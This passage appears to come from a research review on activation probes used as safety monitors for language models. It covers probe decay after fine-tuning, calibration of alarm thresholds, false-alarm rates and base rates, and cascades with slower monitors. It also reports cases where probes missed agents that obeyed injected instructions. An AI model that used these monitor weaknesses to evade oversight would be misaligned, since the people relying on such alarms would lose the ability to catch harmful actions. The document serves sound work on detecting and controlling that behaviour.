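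The length problem carries over to action forecasts that combine scores over many tokens. Jiang and colleagues' reward-hacking probe, for example, averages the eight highest token scores in a turn, so longer turns could raise its scores by chance. A probe that reads only the last prompt token avoids this, although that token's activation still depends on everything before it. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) gives a mild example, using probes that predicted the numerical forecasts a model would make. Probes trained on inputs of length 10 to 20 were slightly less well calibrated on shorter and longer inputs than probes trained on lengths from 3 to 40, a tiny change compared with the one in the Gemini tests.

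### When the model changes

Operators often update a model after someone has trained a probe on it. They may quantize it (store its weights with less precision to save memory) or fine-tune it for a new purpose. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on the last prompt token in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied the same probes after twelve kinds of update.

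Quantization did little harm, lowering the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of tests. Fine-tuning with small adapters caused a drop of that size in about 43 percent of tests, and fine-tuning an already quantized model in 54 percent. The next table shows how the damage varied with what the probe detected, across all types of update.

| What the probe detects | Tests with a large AUROC drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms |
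|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

For every type except personal information, the share of cases caught at a strict false-alarm rate fell much more than the AUROC did. After an update, the high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only about 0.01, but the probe missed another 12 in every 100 cases. An operator who checked only the AUROC might not notice the additional misses.

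The information was usually still present after the update. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller set of tests, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 failures that needed it.

It's uncertain whether realigning the activations would keep a forecast of behaviour accurate. Duan calls the last probe in the table a refusal–compliance monitor, but its labels record whether a prompt is unsafe, not whether the model refused it, so they stay correct after any update. If fine-tuning makes a model accept requests it used to refuse, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, realigning the activations would only restore the outdated forecast that the model will refuse them.

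Training a probe on several versions of a model might make the probe less sensitive to model updates. Wilhelm and colleagues' classifier responded to unseen mixtures of fine-tuning data, but it may have recognised only the adapter.

### From a good ranking to a working alarm

A probe with a high AUROC can make a poor alarm even when the data hasn't obviously changed. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set a limit on false alarms in advance, chose thresholds on one set of cases and applied them unchanged to another.

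One test used a probe on Llama-3.2-3B's activations to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would refuse a request. The text baseline was fairly strong because it combined features of the wording with forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. On 762 requests outside the training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.942 and the text baseline had 0.907. With false alarms limited to 5 percent, the probe caught 71 percent of refusals and the baseline caught 62 percent. Together with Kazei's results, this is good evidence that activations can improve refusal forecasts, though the probe still missed more than a quarter of refusals.

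Gao points out that this advantage can't come from information missing from the prompt, because the model computes its activations from the prompt. A forecaster with the prompt, the model's weights and enough computation could always do as well. The result shows that a simple probe can find useful information that this text baseline did not.

Agents were harder to forecast. Gao used AgentDojo to test forecasts of whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would obey an injected instruction it had just read, and ran each case ten times. A probe on the average activation had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual runs. But at the threshold for a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once.

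For example, suppose 92 percent of harmless cases score below every harmful case, and the other 8 percent score above every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that flags only 5 percent of harmless cases must lie within that top 8 percent, above every harmful case, so it catches no harmful cases. In addition, Gao's AUROC compares single runs, while the false-alarm limit applies to a whole case, which triggers a false alarm if any of its harmless runs scores above the threshold.

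Gao's main probe for this task read only the last token. With a limit of 10 percent, its threshold should have kept false alarms below 8.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the actual rate was 18.7 percent (14 of 75 cases). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, this many false alarms would have occurred less than 0.2 percent of the time. The two sets came from the same benchmark but contained different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the threshold. The text baseline had the same problem, with a false alarm rate of 20 percent.

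Setting a strict threshold also takes many harmless cases. The safest choice is the highest score among the n harmless calibration cases. This threshold is too low if more than 5 percent of future harmless cases would exceed it. The probability of this is at most 0.95ⁿ, the chance that all n calibration cases fall outside the top 5 percent. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 59 independent cases. In another test, with an agent that operated a website, Gao had only 23, and Gao's method set no threshold even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

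Repeated checks raise the false-alarm rate further. If each check of a harmless run has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one after n checks is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23 percent for 5 checks, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. Raghav's episodes without a leak had a median of 23 checks, for which the formula gives 69 percent. His alarm went off in 59 percent of those episodes.

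### One harmful action in a thousand

Tests usually contain many harmful cases so that researchers can measure how many the probe catches. Harmful actions may be rare in normal use, and most of the probe's alarms will then be false even if its error rates are the same as in the tests.

Suppose a probe flags 80 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. In 100,000 actions, it flags 80 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about 1.6 percent of its alarms are correct. In a test where half the actions are harmful, 94 percent of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

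To make half the alarms correct while still catching 80 percent of harmful actions, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.08 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a threshold meets that limit would take at least 3,700 independent harmless cases, by the same reasoning that gave Gao's figure of 59, and all of them would have to come from the setting where the probe will run. Few studies in this literature have that many.

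Such a probe can still serve as a first filter, as Fayyazi and colleagues propose. It reduces 100,000 actions to 5,075 for a slower monitor to check. If that monitor confirms 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the false alarms, it flags 72 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. About 42 percent of the final alarms are then correct. This assumes that the probe and the monitor don't tend to make the same mistakes, which is doubtful if both react to the same alarming words.

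Kramár and colleagues tested this kind of arrangement for detecting malicious requests. Their probe classified the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones, about 8 percent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and made fewer errors, although the margins of error were wide. Uncertain action forecasts could be sent to a second model in the same way if there is time before the agent acts.
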